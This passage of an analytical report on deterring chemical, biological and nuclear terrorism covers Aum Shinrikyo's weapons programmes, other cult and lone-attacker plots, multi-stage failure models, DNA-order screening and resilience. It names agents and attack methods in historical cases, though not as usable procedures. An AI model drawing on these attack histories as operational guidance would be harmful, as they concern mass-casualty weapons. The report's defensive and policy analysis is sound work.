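Most criminal groups want money, and too much attention hurts their business. In May 2021 DarkSide, a gang that rented out ransomware, was behind an attack on Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. DarkSide announced that it wanted to make money, not to create problems for society, and promised to check its customers' targets in future.

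A few days later DarkSide told its customers that it had lost control of its servers and was closing because of American pressure. The FBI recovered most of the bitcoin Colonial had paid. BlackMatter, a gang that probably included some of the same people, soon appeared and promised not to attack pipelines or hospitals. It attacked an American grain cooperative in September and closed that autumn.

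DarkSide was easier to frighten than Islamic State because its members wanted to stay rich and free, and could earn nearly as much from less important companies. But they had caused a crisis by accident and were not trying to kill anyone. Their retreat suggests how criminals might react when they cause more disruption than they intended. It is weaker evidence of how a gang would act if someone paid it to take part in a mass-casualty attack.

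Being under attack can also make criminals less careful. In December 2023 the FBI seized websites belonging to ALPHV, another ransomware gang. ALPHV responded by lifting its ban on attacking hospitals, which its customers had not always obeyed. American agencies later reported that health care had become its most common target. In February 2024 one of its customers attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American medical system. The FBI had good reason to act, but the seizure left ALPHV with less to gain from restraint.

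### Which groups pursue these weapons

Comparing many groups avoids relying on a few famous ones. In *Connections Can Be Toxic* (2012), Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer combined records of CBRN activity with a database of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1998 and 2005. They found that groups with more alliances were more likely to have pursued CBRN weapons, as were groups based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. Allies can pass on knowledge and contacts, much as al-Qaeda did when it trained Zarqawi in its camps. His followers later used chlorine in Iraq.

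Intelligence services also watch well-connected groups more closely, so they are more likely to discover what those groups are doing. A small, isolated group could buy poison without appearing in the data. Al-Qaeda had unusually many allies and an unusually strong interest in these weapons, and its network may account for much of the pattern.

Very few groups in such databases have pursued CBRN weapons, which limits what the results can predict. If 5 percent of groups pursued them and having many allies doubled the chance, 90 percent of groups with many allies would still not pursue them. The results also cover only the pursuit of these weapons, not their use.

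In *Choose Your Weapon* (2019), Gabriel Koehler-Derrick and Daniel Milton explained terrorists' choice of weapons by their strategy and limited resources. This approach makes sense because a group that wants to kill people always has other ways to do it. In 2016 a man with no training from any terrorist group shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the 2001 anthrax letters killed. A group that can get guns and explosives needs a particular reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work.

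## Apocalyptic cults and lone attackers

The armed groups in the previous section wanted something that other people could give or withhold, but some attackers do not. A few want the world to end, so they seek the ruin that follows an attack. Others have ordinary grievances but plan to die, so they have no reason to fear prison. Still others expect never to be identified.

Under the decision rule from the first section, all of them either have little to lose from punishment or think it very unlikely, so reducing their chance of success is more likely to deter them than making the penalty harsher. Real attackers fit these descriptions less neatly than the theory suggests. Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, preached the end of the world but later hid from the police in a cramped compartment inside one of the cult's buildings.

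### People who might want everyone dead

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that researchers have studied dangerous technologies far more than the people who might use them. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Who would destroy the world?" (2016) asks readers to imagine two worlds. In one, nearly everyone can get weapons able to destroy the planet. In the other, a single such weapon exists, and only a quarter of the population can get it. Despite having fewer weapons, the second world is no safer if its people are violent and those in the first are peaceful.

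IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* gives an early list of potential destroyers, starting with artificial intelligence. Torres divides the humans on it into four types. Apocalyptic believers expect a better world to follow the catastrophe. Radical environmentalists think nature would be better off without people. A third type might reach the same conclusion from a moral theory, for example that ending all life is the surest way to end suffering. The last type has idiosyncratic motives, such as rage at everyone.

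Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, belongs to the last type. He wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill mankind, but he and Dylan Klebold planned to kill hundreds of people at their school with bombs. The main bombs failed, and they shot 13 people dead. Counting everyone who expresses such a wish would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger, while counting only attempts would miss people who lacked the means.

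Bale and Ackerman, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, define terrorism as violence against victims that is meant to influence a wider audience. Someone who wants to kill everybody has no audience to influence. He also has no constituency to offend, a risk that probably helped restrain bin Laden.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later added the different question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened. The question comes from the researcher Luke Kemp, whose "Agents of Doom" are mainly powerful governments and companies that create large risks without wanting a disaster. Kemp has a good point, since a few governments control thousands of nuclear warheads and no misanthrope controls any. But threats can still influence those governments, so the rarer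 actors need separate treatment.

### Aum Shinrikyo's beliefs and money

Most of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who contributed to the early stages of that research, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Asahara was a partly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 his movement had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its followers included doctors and scientists. According to CTC Sentinel, they had donated hundreds of millions of dollars.

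In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would help to prevent. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and eventually that they should bring it about. Bleek thinks Japan's 1990 parliamentary election caused the last change. The cult spent about $7 million on its campaign and won hardly any votes.

The cult had already begun killing by then. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Early in 1989 his men strangled the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave. That November they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen senior members carried out most of the cult's crimes, and each crime made it harder for them to leave, because leaving would have meant answering for what they had already done. Danzig and colleagues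 found no evident resistance when the leaders moved from strangling to germs and gas.

### Years of failed biological work

Members first tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. In 1990 they sprayed large volumes of liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police noticed nothing. One member had fallen into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning.

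In 1993 the cult released what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Again there is no sign that anyone was harmed. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting time on it.

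Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous strain of either microbe. He adds that even with one, the cult would probably have failed at several later stages. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little experience with bacteria, and much of the necessary skill comes only from practice.

The cult's organisation made this worse. The leaders did the important work themselves to keep it secret, so they could not use most members' skills or ask outsiders for help. Asahara could give a project money and people overnight, but he gave them to favourites with poor judgement, and he lost interest quickly. His followers also looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and earthquake machines, and they bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. People who disagreed with the leaders risked their lives.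 In 1994, inside the cult's compound, senior members killed two followers, one of whom Asahara suspected of spying.

### Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On the night of 27 June 1994, its members released sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They were trying to kill three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Other Violent Incidents* records eight deaths and about 140 injuries, while the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* gives seven deaths and about 500 injuries. The higher death count probably includes a woman who died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. The police at first suspected her husband, who had reported the attack.

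The cult also used the nerve agent VX against individuals. Japanese courts found that VX killed a man in Osaka in December 1994. Asahara had wrongly taken him for a spy. The courts' finding contradicts Bleek, who writes that all of the cult's assassination attempts with agents other than sarin failed.

On the morning of 20 March 1995, five senior members released sarin in carriages on three Tokyo subway lines that meet near the headquarters of the National Police Agency. Thirteen people died, by the ministry's count, and more than 5,800 later received compensation as injured victims. Another widely used figure for the injured is 6,252, but Danzig and colleagues caution that this count was very broad and that probably only hundreds of people were seriously hurt. The attack qualifies as a mass-casualty attack only if the count includes people who were not seriously hurt.

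In CTC Sentinel, Bergen concludes from the case of Aum Shinrikyo that even rich terrorists with scientific training could not build true weapons of mass destruction. Danzig and colleagues see the same case as a warning, because the cult kept trying after accidents and failures, and its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. The cult had nearly finished a factory that could have made far more sarin. Both readings are reasonable, but Bergen's relies heavily on the death toll of an attack that the cult carried out in a hurry.

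### A raid that the cult saw coming

Japanese newspapers began linking Aum to sarin in January 1995. The cult then got rid of most of its sarin to hide the evidence, and two months later had to rush to make a small, impure batch. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* says Asahara ordered the attack to prevent a police raid he thought was imminent. Asahara never explained himself coherently in court, so his motive has to be inferred largely from what his followers said.

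The attack barely delayed the police, who raided the cult's buildings two days later and arrested Asahara on 16 May. At least four-fifths of the members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 of his followers in July 2018.

The prospect of punishment seems to have brought the attack forward. To use invented values, suppose an attack with the sarin he had was worth 20 to Asahara, and an attack with the finished factory would be worth 60 if the police did not raid the cult first. If he thought the chance of a raid was 10 percent, waiting would be worth 54. At 90 percent, it would be worth only 6, so he would attack at once. He would stop waiting when he thought the chance was higher than two in three. A heavier sentence would not change his decision, because he would expect to lose the cult either way.

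Danzig and colleagues judged that the looming raid led Aum to launch a premature and much less destructive attack, so police pressure may have saved more lives than the attack took. Pressure had also worked in 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. Fearing a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it did not restart the biological work until 1992. Fear of the police changed how and when Aum worked on these weapons, but not its decision to have them. In this report's terms, that is closer to denial than to deterrence by punishment.

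A raid that the target can see coming for weeks is probably the worst arrangement. The Japanese police were very slow to act against Aum Shinrikyo, partly because they were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. Japan also had no law specifically banning the making of poison gas, according to *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). Parliament passed such a law the month after the subway attack.

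### The Covenant, the Rajneeshees and R.I.S.E.

The FBI handled an American group differently. The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord was a white supremacist Christian sect with a fortified compound in Arkansas. It had stored about 30 gallons of cyanide and planned to poison the water supplies of large American cities, though this was far too little to poison a city's water. Its members thought the attack would hasten the return of the Messiah, and that God would make sure the poison killed only the right people.

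In April 1985 several hundred officers surrounded the compound and negotiated for four days, until the sect's leader, James Ellison, surrendered without a fight. His followers had expected a final battle against the government, so anyone judging by their beliefs alone would have predicted a worse ending. Schelling's point about assurance may partly explain the surrender, since the people inside could see that they would live if they came out. But unlike Aum, the sect also had no weapon ready to use against a city.

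The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, made more people ill with a biological weapon than Aum did. Their commune in Oregon had a modest aim, to win control of the county government in the November 1984 election. That autumn, members contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants in The Dalles to test whether they could make voters too sick to go to the polls. The attack made 751 people ill and put at least 45 in hospital, but nobody died.

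The Rajneeshees chose a microbe that rarely kills, and they never claimed responsibility, because the plan depended on the outbreak looking natural. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The attack was discovered only a year later, after Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. Investigators then found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. Two leaders went to prison and served less than three years. Anonymity made this attack possible, much as it did Bruce Ivins's, if the FBI was right about him.

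R.I.S.E. was far more ambitious. Two college students in Chicago, aged 18 and 19, founded it in 1971 because they thought people were destroying nature. They wanted to kill nearly all of humanity with disease and start again with a small, carefully chosen group. As they ran into practical problems, they narrowed the plan to the area around Chicago. One of them grew some bacteria. The plot needed helpers, but the founders struggled to find people willing to take part in mass killing. Two recruits were horrified when they learned the details and went to the FBI, and police arrested the founders in January 1972.

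### A bomb at a fertility clinic

On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The clinic was not seeing patients that day, and its stored embryos survived.

Bartkus left recordings saying he was angry that he had been brought into existence without his consent. He called himself a "pro-mortalist", meaning someone who thinks death is better than life. He fits Torres's third type, people who might kill because of a moral theory. Antinatalism, the better-known view that it is wrong to have children, does not imply that anyone should kill, and most people who hold it reject violence. In June the FBI arrested Daniel Park, from Washington state, and accused him of sending Bartkus chemicals for the bomb. Park died in custody later that month.

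Bartkus's stated principles implied that every death would be an improvement, but he attacked a symbol of reproduction and left an explanation for the public. There is no evidence that he tried to get a biological or chemical weapon. His case shows that the motive exists outside academic philosophy, and that someone who has it may still care more about making a point than about killing as many people as possible.

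### The record of ricin plots

Ricin attracts people who work alone because castor beans are easy to buy. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor with alleged links to Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. CTC Sentinel reports that he was carrying castor-bean material suitable for making ricin. He had more scientific education than most plotters, but he had not used a weapon, and his arrest does not prove his guilt.

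Earlier ricin plots also failed. Kamel Bourgass, an al-Qaeda supporter in Britain, had recipes and ingredients in 2003, but government scientists found no ricin. He killed a policeman with a kitchen knife while resisting arrest. In 2018 an Islamic State supporter in Cologne made some ricin, but German police arrested him before he could use it. Ricin is deadly when injected, as in the murder of Georgi Markov, but it spreads poorly through the air, so it is much better suited to murder than to mass killing.

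Two Americans, James Dutschke and Shannon Richardson, separately mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama in 2013. Dutschke tried to frame a local rival and Richardson tried to frame her husband, but the FBI arrested each of them within three weeks of the mailing. These cases suggest that would-be poisoners overestimate their chances of staying anonymous, though a poisoning that nobody detected would not appear in the record.

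### How rare the motive is

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people want to destroy humanity and would act on it, and surveys are of little use for making one. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, who study what they call a "need for chaos", found that about 24 percent of Americans in their sample agreed that society should be burned to the ground, but hardly any of them will act on that view. Even if nobody in a survey of 10,000 people wanted to kill everyone, the true rate could still be as high as one in 3,300 (at 95 percent confidence), or about 1.8 million adults worldwide.

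In the Maryland database of CBRN incidents, people with idiosyncratic motives account for 11 percent of cases, or fewer than 60 in about a quarter of a century. Most of them had much smaller aims than ending the world. Because the database includes only cases that became public, it can show which weapons plotters chose and who they said they were, but not how many others had the same wish and gave up early or never knew where to start.

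Records of mass killings cover far more cases and also give some evidence about motive. In the United States, people who kill four or more victims most often kill members of their own family. Others attack a workplace, a school or a group they hate. The killers usually target people they resent, or others who represent those people, which is a narrower aim than killing everyone.

Airline pilots provide a rough check, because each of them has the means to kill a hundred or more people on any working day. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for Germanwings, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators have concluded or suspected that a pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in perhaps half a dozen cases since 1980, and some of those findings are disputed. If an average of 200,000 airline pilots were working over 40 years,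 that is about one case for every 1.3 million years of work.

Pilots are medically screened and usually sit beside a colleague, so the rate among the public could be higher. But suicidal pilots seem mainly to want to die, and they accept the deaths of the people on board. Wanting to kill everyone is presumably much rarer. R.I.S.E. and Aum are the only groups described here that both wanted something close to that and worked on a weapon. Two cases in half a century are too few to give a reliable rate, but even a very low rate would matter if the necessary skill became common.

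### Why they choose guns, vehicles and explosives

Anders Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but he used a bomb and guns to kill 77 people in July 2011. Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he ever had the bacterium. In 2000 Russian police arrested a group of Aum followers who had also chosen bombs, which they planned to use to force Asahara's release from prison.

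Guns and vehicles need little preparation, and an attacker can be fairly sure they will work. An Islamic State supporter killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, cited in CTC Sentinel, found that terrorists usually prefer technology that is accessible and reliable. Lack of education doesn't fully explain this preference. Bergen and a colleague found that more than half of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks had been to university. Their most common subject was engineering, which is more useful for making bombs than biological weapons.

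Some attackers who used guns would have used a deadlier weapon if they could, so the choice of a gun is not evidence of how many people an attacker wanted to kill. Others want to face their victims or become famous. A disease that appears days later, with no visible attacker, would not let them do either, so they would be much less interested in biological weapons even if these were easy to make.

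### Shame, family and fear of failure

People who plan to die can still care about what happens to others and what others will think of them. In 1984 Kerry Noble, second-in-command of the Covenant, carried a bomb into a gay church in Kansas City. By his own account, he sat among the congregation, thought about what the bomb would do to them, and left with it. He later helped negotiate the sect's surrender. Noble has told this story many times since renouncing the movement, and it flatters him, but he did not set off the bomb.

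Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who took part in Aum's subway attack, also hesitated. He later said he had looked at a woman on the train and realised she might die, but he released the sarin anyway. Noble was alone when he decided, whereas Hayashi had orders from a man he believed to be holy and colleagues carrying out the same attack on other trains. After his arrest, Hayashi was one of the first senior members to confess.

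Fear of failure probably stops more people than shame does. Someone who hopes to be remembered has a strong reason to avoid a weapon that may not work, and few plotters have kept going after failing, as Aum did.

Many attackers also tell someone beforehand. Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 mass public shooters in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found that about 47 percent had revealed their plans. Those who did were more likely to have been suicidal or in counselling, and the researchers interpreted many of the disclosures as cries for help. A friend or doctor who responds in time may give such a person a reason to live, and therefore something to lose. The researchers found no sign that the rest had told anyone, and people planning a secret poisoning have even more reason to keep quiet. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over 17 years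 without being caught. He then persuaded newspapers to publish his essay against industrial society, and his brother recognised the writing and went to the FBI.

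## Making attacks fail

Theodore Kaczynski needed little more than a cabin, some tools and the post to carry out his bombings. Killing thousands of people at once takes more steps, and an attacker can fail at any of them. Guards, police, laboratories and hospitals can therefore lower the chance of success (p in the first section's decision rule), even if nobody knows what the attacker wants or whether he fears death.

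### A chain of stages

Suppose an attacker has to find capable people, pay for the work, obtain the material, turn it into a weapon, get it to the target and set it off. If he has a 50 percent chance of completing each stage once he has completed the earlier ones, his chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. If better guards cut his chance of obtaining the material to 10 percent, his overall chance falls to about 0.3 percent. The plot is then five times less likely to succeed, even though the guards still fail to stop one in ten of the attackers who reach that stage.

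The security analyst Michael Levi applied this reasoning to nuclear plots in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), where he proposed a "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", under which whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong. A seller may be a policeman, an accident may kill the people doing the work, border guards may find the material, or the finished bomb may not explode. Potter explains in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists* that a defence made of several mediocre layers can therefore work well, because it has to stop the plot only once.

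A plot's overall chance of success is much harder to estimate. Levi calculated that terrorists with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of ten obstacles would have about an 11 percent chance of clearing them all. The political scientist John Mueller counted twenty obstacles and gave the terrorists even odds at each, which comes to about one chance in a million. Neither man had measured the odds at each obstacle. The number of obstacles is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one obstacle into two and giving both parts the original odds makes an unchanged plot look harder.

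Bunn (2020), in *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*, ran one model with two sets of assumptions. The chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years was 27 percent under the pessimistic set and 0.78 percent under the optimistic one. The pessimistic set assumed six times as many attempts, each nearly seven times as likely to succeed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often anyone tries, which better security does not resolve.

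Experience has not settled the question either. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, judged that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb within a decade unless governments did more to prevent it. He bet $51 against $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and in NDU Press (2018) he describes being happy to lose. But even if Bunn's pessimistic figure were right, there would be a 73 percent chance of a decade passing without an attack.

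After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told the British government that the group had to be lucky only once, but "You will have to be lucky always" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). This is compatible with Levi's law, which applies within a single plot, where the attacker has to succeed at every stage. The IRA's warning applies across many plots, because the defenders have to stop every one. If each plot has a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding, 44 plots give an even chance of at least one success. At 0.3 percent, it would take about 220.

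### When one advantage helps at every stage

Estimating the chance of success at each stage separately and multiplying the results can understate the chance that a plot succeeds, because the same things tend to cause success at every stage. Suppose a plot has six stages. Half of all plots have an excellent scientist and a 0.9 chance at each stage, while the other half have nobody competent and a 0.1 chance. Averaged across all plots, the chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying that across six stages gives 1.6 percent. But the plots with an excellent scientist complete all six stages 53 percent of the time and the others almost never do, so the overall chance is about 27 percent.

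A good tool can have a similar effect. If it raises the chance of success at three of the six stages from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of completing all six rises from 1.6 percent to 6.4 percent, although no single stage has become easy.

Attackers also choose where to strike. Bunn points out that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may look for the worst-protected building and plan for the main safety system and its backup to fail together. Insiders are especially dangerous because their jobs help them with several stages of an attack. According to Bunn, the known thefts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium all involved insiders. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, he was an insider who already had the strain, the equipment, the training and a reason to be in the laboratory at night.

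These connections can also help defenders. One informer can ruin every stage of a plot, and a group that loses its only competent scientist may be unable to finish any of the work.

### Skill that nobody writes down

Biological weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined how this affected the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum Shinrikyo's. A Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had an existing plant's written instructions for producing anthrax, but it still needed several years and help from experienced staff to make the process work.

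Organisation mattered as much as individual talent. A review on Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that a programme needs good incentives, contact between its teams, and close links between successive phases of the work. Secrecy interferes with all of these. It also forces leaders to trust what their managers tell them, which makes it easier for the managers to steal or to exaggerate their results.

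The reviewer rightly accepts that none of these programmes achieved much militarily, but they did not necessarily all fail technically. The weapons that President Nixon gave up probably worked. Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is stronger for Iraq and Aum than for the two superpowers, which had the money and time to overcome the difficulties she describes. Her cases also predate much of modern biotechnology, and kits and automated equipment can replace some practical skill.

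People have often overestimated how quickly that would happen. The 2014 paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a 2008 prediction of a world in which "practically anybody with an average IQ" could create new organisms in a garage. The paper treats the idea that amateur biologists would become a resource for terrorists as a myth. Nearly two decades after the prediction, no amateur biologist is known to have carried out such an attack. But creating organisms may still be getting easier, only more slowly than predicted.

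### Failing is not the same as being deterred

Difficulty can make an attack fail even if the attacker doesn't know about it, but it deters him only if he does. For example, a group might value a successful mass-casualty attack at 1,000 and an ordinary bombing at 15. If the group correctly puts its chance of success with the larger attack at 0.3 percent, that attack has an expected value of 3, so it chooses the bombing. If it wrongly puts the chance at 10 percent, the expected value is 100, so it attempts the larger attack and almost certainly fails.

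A group that is trying and failing to build a mass-casualty weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo was for years, is more dangerous than one that has not started, even though neither carries out an attack. Its members may learn from their mistakes or find a skilled recruit, and any new tool would help them immediately. A group that has not started would have to notice that the task had become easier and then start from the beginning.

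*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technical limits, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they easily could. The first claim fits the history of failed plots well, but the second has much less support because so few known groups have worked towards killing on that scale.

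Some defences work mostly by changing what attackers expect. Potter notes that several analysts have found groups such as al-Qaeda to be cautious about operations, with members willing to risk their lives but not for an attack that seems futile. Levi therefore wanted police to pose as sellers of nuclear material, so that a few well-publicised arrests would make buyers suspect every real seller of being a policeman. He was less keen on having governments buy up stolen material to keep it from terrorists, because the extra demand could encourage more thefts.

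Levi also used figures from the cocaine trade to show why imperfect border controls may be enough. By American estimates, cocaine leaving South America for the United States in 2004 had a 35 to 70 percent chance of arriving. A smuggler can accept those odds because he sends many loads and the ones that arrive pay for the rest. A terrorist group with enough uranium for one bomb would lose its only load if it were intercepted.

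### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Defenders also need to know which attackers are most likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares large numbers of people with few resources to the handful of actors with many. In its model, an actor who already intends harm must pass a set number of independent steps, and the actor's "power" determines the chance of passing each one. This chance follows an S-shaped curve, so extra power helps most in the middle of the range and hardly at all at either end. Power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

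They found that if a biological attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, a weak actor quickly becomes the more likely culprit. The table shows why, using simpler assumptions than theirs. It assumes 10,000 weak actors with a 0.1 chance of success at each step and 10 powerful actors with a 0.9 chance, each making one attempt.

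| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Going from six steps to two barely changes the strong actors' chances of success, which were already high, but it makes the weak ones 10,000 times as likely to succeed. A technology that removes steps therefore changes who is dangerous as well as how much danger there is. *Who Should We Fear More* finds that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits success the most. Making one step very difficult may therefore be more effective than making several steps slightly harder.

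The model's assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful, for the reasons already given. The model also starts with actors who intend to attack, so it leaves out most of what restrains governments. If only one in a hundred strong actors tried, the six-step figure of 5.3 would fall to about 0.05, which is still higher than the figure for weak actors if all of them tried.

A new disease would have to spread to cause a global catastrophe, and Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that making one that spreads is by far the hardest step. Whether a disease spreads depends more on the people and places it encounters than on its genes, and if nobody has collected data on those people and places, no amount of computing can supply it. Montague concludes that only a well-funded programme could create such a disease, and that governments should concentrate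 on finding those programmes instead of restricting thousands of ordinary biologists.

Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says blamed weak actors for most of the danger. In their abstract they say nearly the opposite, except when there are few steps, so the two papers are closer than he suggests. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a lone amateur could design a new pandemic, but he offers no measurement to support his claim that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. His argument also concerns novel diseases and global catastrophes, and an attack that killed several thousand people would not require a new disease, or even a contagious one.

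### Guarding materials

For nuclear weapons, the hardest step is probably getting the material, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only states produce them. Levi called state stockpiles the "gateways to nuclear terrorism". According to Bunn, by 2020 more than half of the countries that had ever held such material had got rid of all of it, and most of the worst security weaknesses elsewhere were gone.

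Levi compares the remaining stocks to the gold in Fort Knox. The stocks are harder to guard because they travel between sites and some countries had never made a full physical inventory, whereas the gold hardly ever moves and its amount is known exactly. Bunn counted about 20 seizures of stolen material in 25 years, from some 300 facilities worldwide. That is roughly one seizure per 375 years of a facility's operation, although several may have come from the same theft. He thinks security depends much more on staff attitudes than on equipment, partly because people don't like to report a colleague.

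Chemical and biological materials have many sources, so they are harder to lock up than plutonium. The Tamil Tigers took their chlorine from a paper mill, and dangerous microbes occur in nature and in many legitimate laboratories. Controls can still hinder a person with no money or scientific post, but they can't provide the near-guarantee that locking up all the world's plutonium would.

### Screening DNA orders

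Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the genes of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and have staff examine anything suspicious before filling the order. Screening is useful because it adds an obstacle where a would-be attacker has to deal with a stranger.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to make both kinds of check compulsory. They also want companies to screen sequences by what they do, to catch dangerous DNA that does not closely match anything on a list. Benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the buyer's laboratory, would have to block dangerous sequences, and sellers would have to check who was buying them. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) proposes another check before a sequence is made, on the records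 of how it was designed.

Screening DNA orders is aimed at outsiders who lack a dangerous organism and the means to produce one. It could cut their chance of completing one stage of an attack from 0.5 to 0.1. It would not have stopped the anthrax letters, because the strain came from an existing stock, and a government with its own laboratories doesn't need a company to make its DNA. Screening can also hinder legitimate research, since many of the people with a good reason to order suspicious sequences are working on vaccines.

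### Noticing preparations

Plotters who get past these controls may still leave traces. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a study by the American research institute RAND, gives the example of someone who tries several AI models, asks several DNA companies for quotes and buys equipment from separate suppliers. Each company sees only one slightly odd customer, so the pattern becomes visible only if somebody can combine their reports.

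Combining unrelated checks can greatly reduce the number of innocent people police have to investigate. Suppose ten of a million customers are planning an attack, and a check flags all ten along with 1 percent of the innocent ones. Police would have about 10,000 innocent people to investigate. If they investigated only those also flagged by a second, unrelated check with the same error rate, they would have about 100. In practice, though, the checks are related. A scientist studying a dangerous virus will ask unusual questions, order unusual DNA and buy unusual equipment, so the same innocent people would keep appearing on every list. It is therefore important for investigators to know who has a legitimate reason to do such work.

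### Making an attack less worthwhile

Vaccines, hospitals and disease surveillance can limit the harm a weapon causes, though they cannot stop anyone from releasing it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues base "deterrence by resilience" on this idea in their Belfer Center report of August 2026. They argue that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are putting biological capabilities within reach of many more people, and that punishment and denial are therefore "increasingly insufficient". In their view, a country should instead make its enemies doubt that a biological attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage.

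Their recommendations include testing sewage across the country and sequencing the genetic material found in it, which could reveal a disease nobody was looking for. They also want researchers to prepare prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and hospitals to keep clinical trials ready to start. Private companies would agree in advance to make laboratories and factories available to the government in an emergency, as American airlines already do with aircraft. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* similarly considers deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents together, which makes the expense easier to justify even if no attack comes.

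Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use the name for more than resilience. They also include DNA screening, rules for AI companies and better attribution, which are ordinary forms of denial and punishment. Their argument for vaccines and surveillance is still distinct, and it can be tested with the decision rule.

A government that wants to cripple an enemy's army for a month might have a 0.5 chance of success, value success at 100, and expect to lose 20 from punishment and 10 from making the attempt. Attacking would then be worth 20 (0.5 × 100 − 20 − 10). If vaccines and quick detection meant that the army would recover in a few days, success might be worth only 30, and attacking would be worth −15 (0.5 × 30 − 20 − 10). The government would no longer have a reason to attack, even if an attack were certain to make some soldiers ill.

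Another attacker might expect to die and be content with any deaths. He has the same chance of success and the same costs but no fear of punishment, so attacking is worth 40 to him. Good hospitals might save most of the victims and reduce the value of success from 100 to 90, but the attack would still be worth 35 to him. Resilience would save many lives without deterring him.

Other attackers fall between these two. Ayman al-Zawahiri reportedly cancelled the New York gas attack for something better, and a leader who wants a spectacle may lose interest if the likely result is a few dozen patients. Resilience should in theory strongly deter people who want to kill nearly everyone, like the founders of R.I.S.E., because it puts their aim out of reach. But they would have to believe that it does, and R.I.S.E.'s founders were poor judges of what was feasible.

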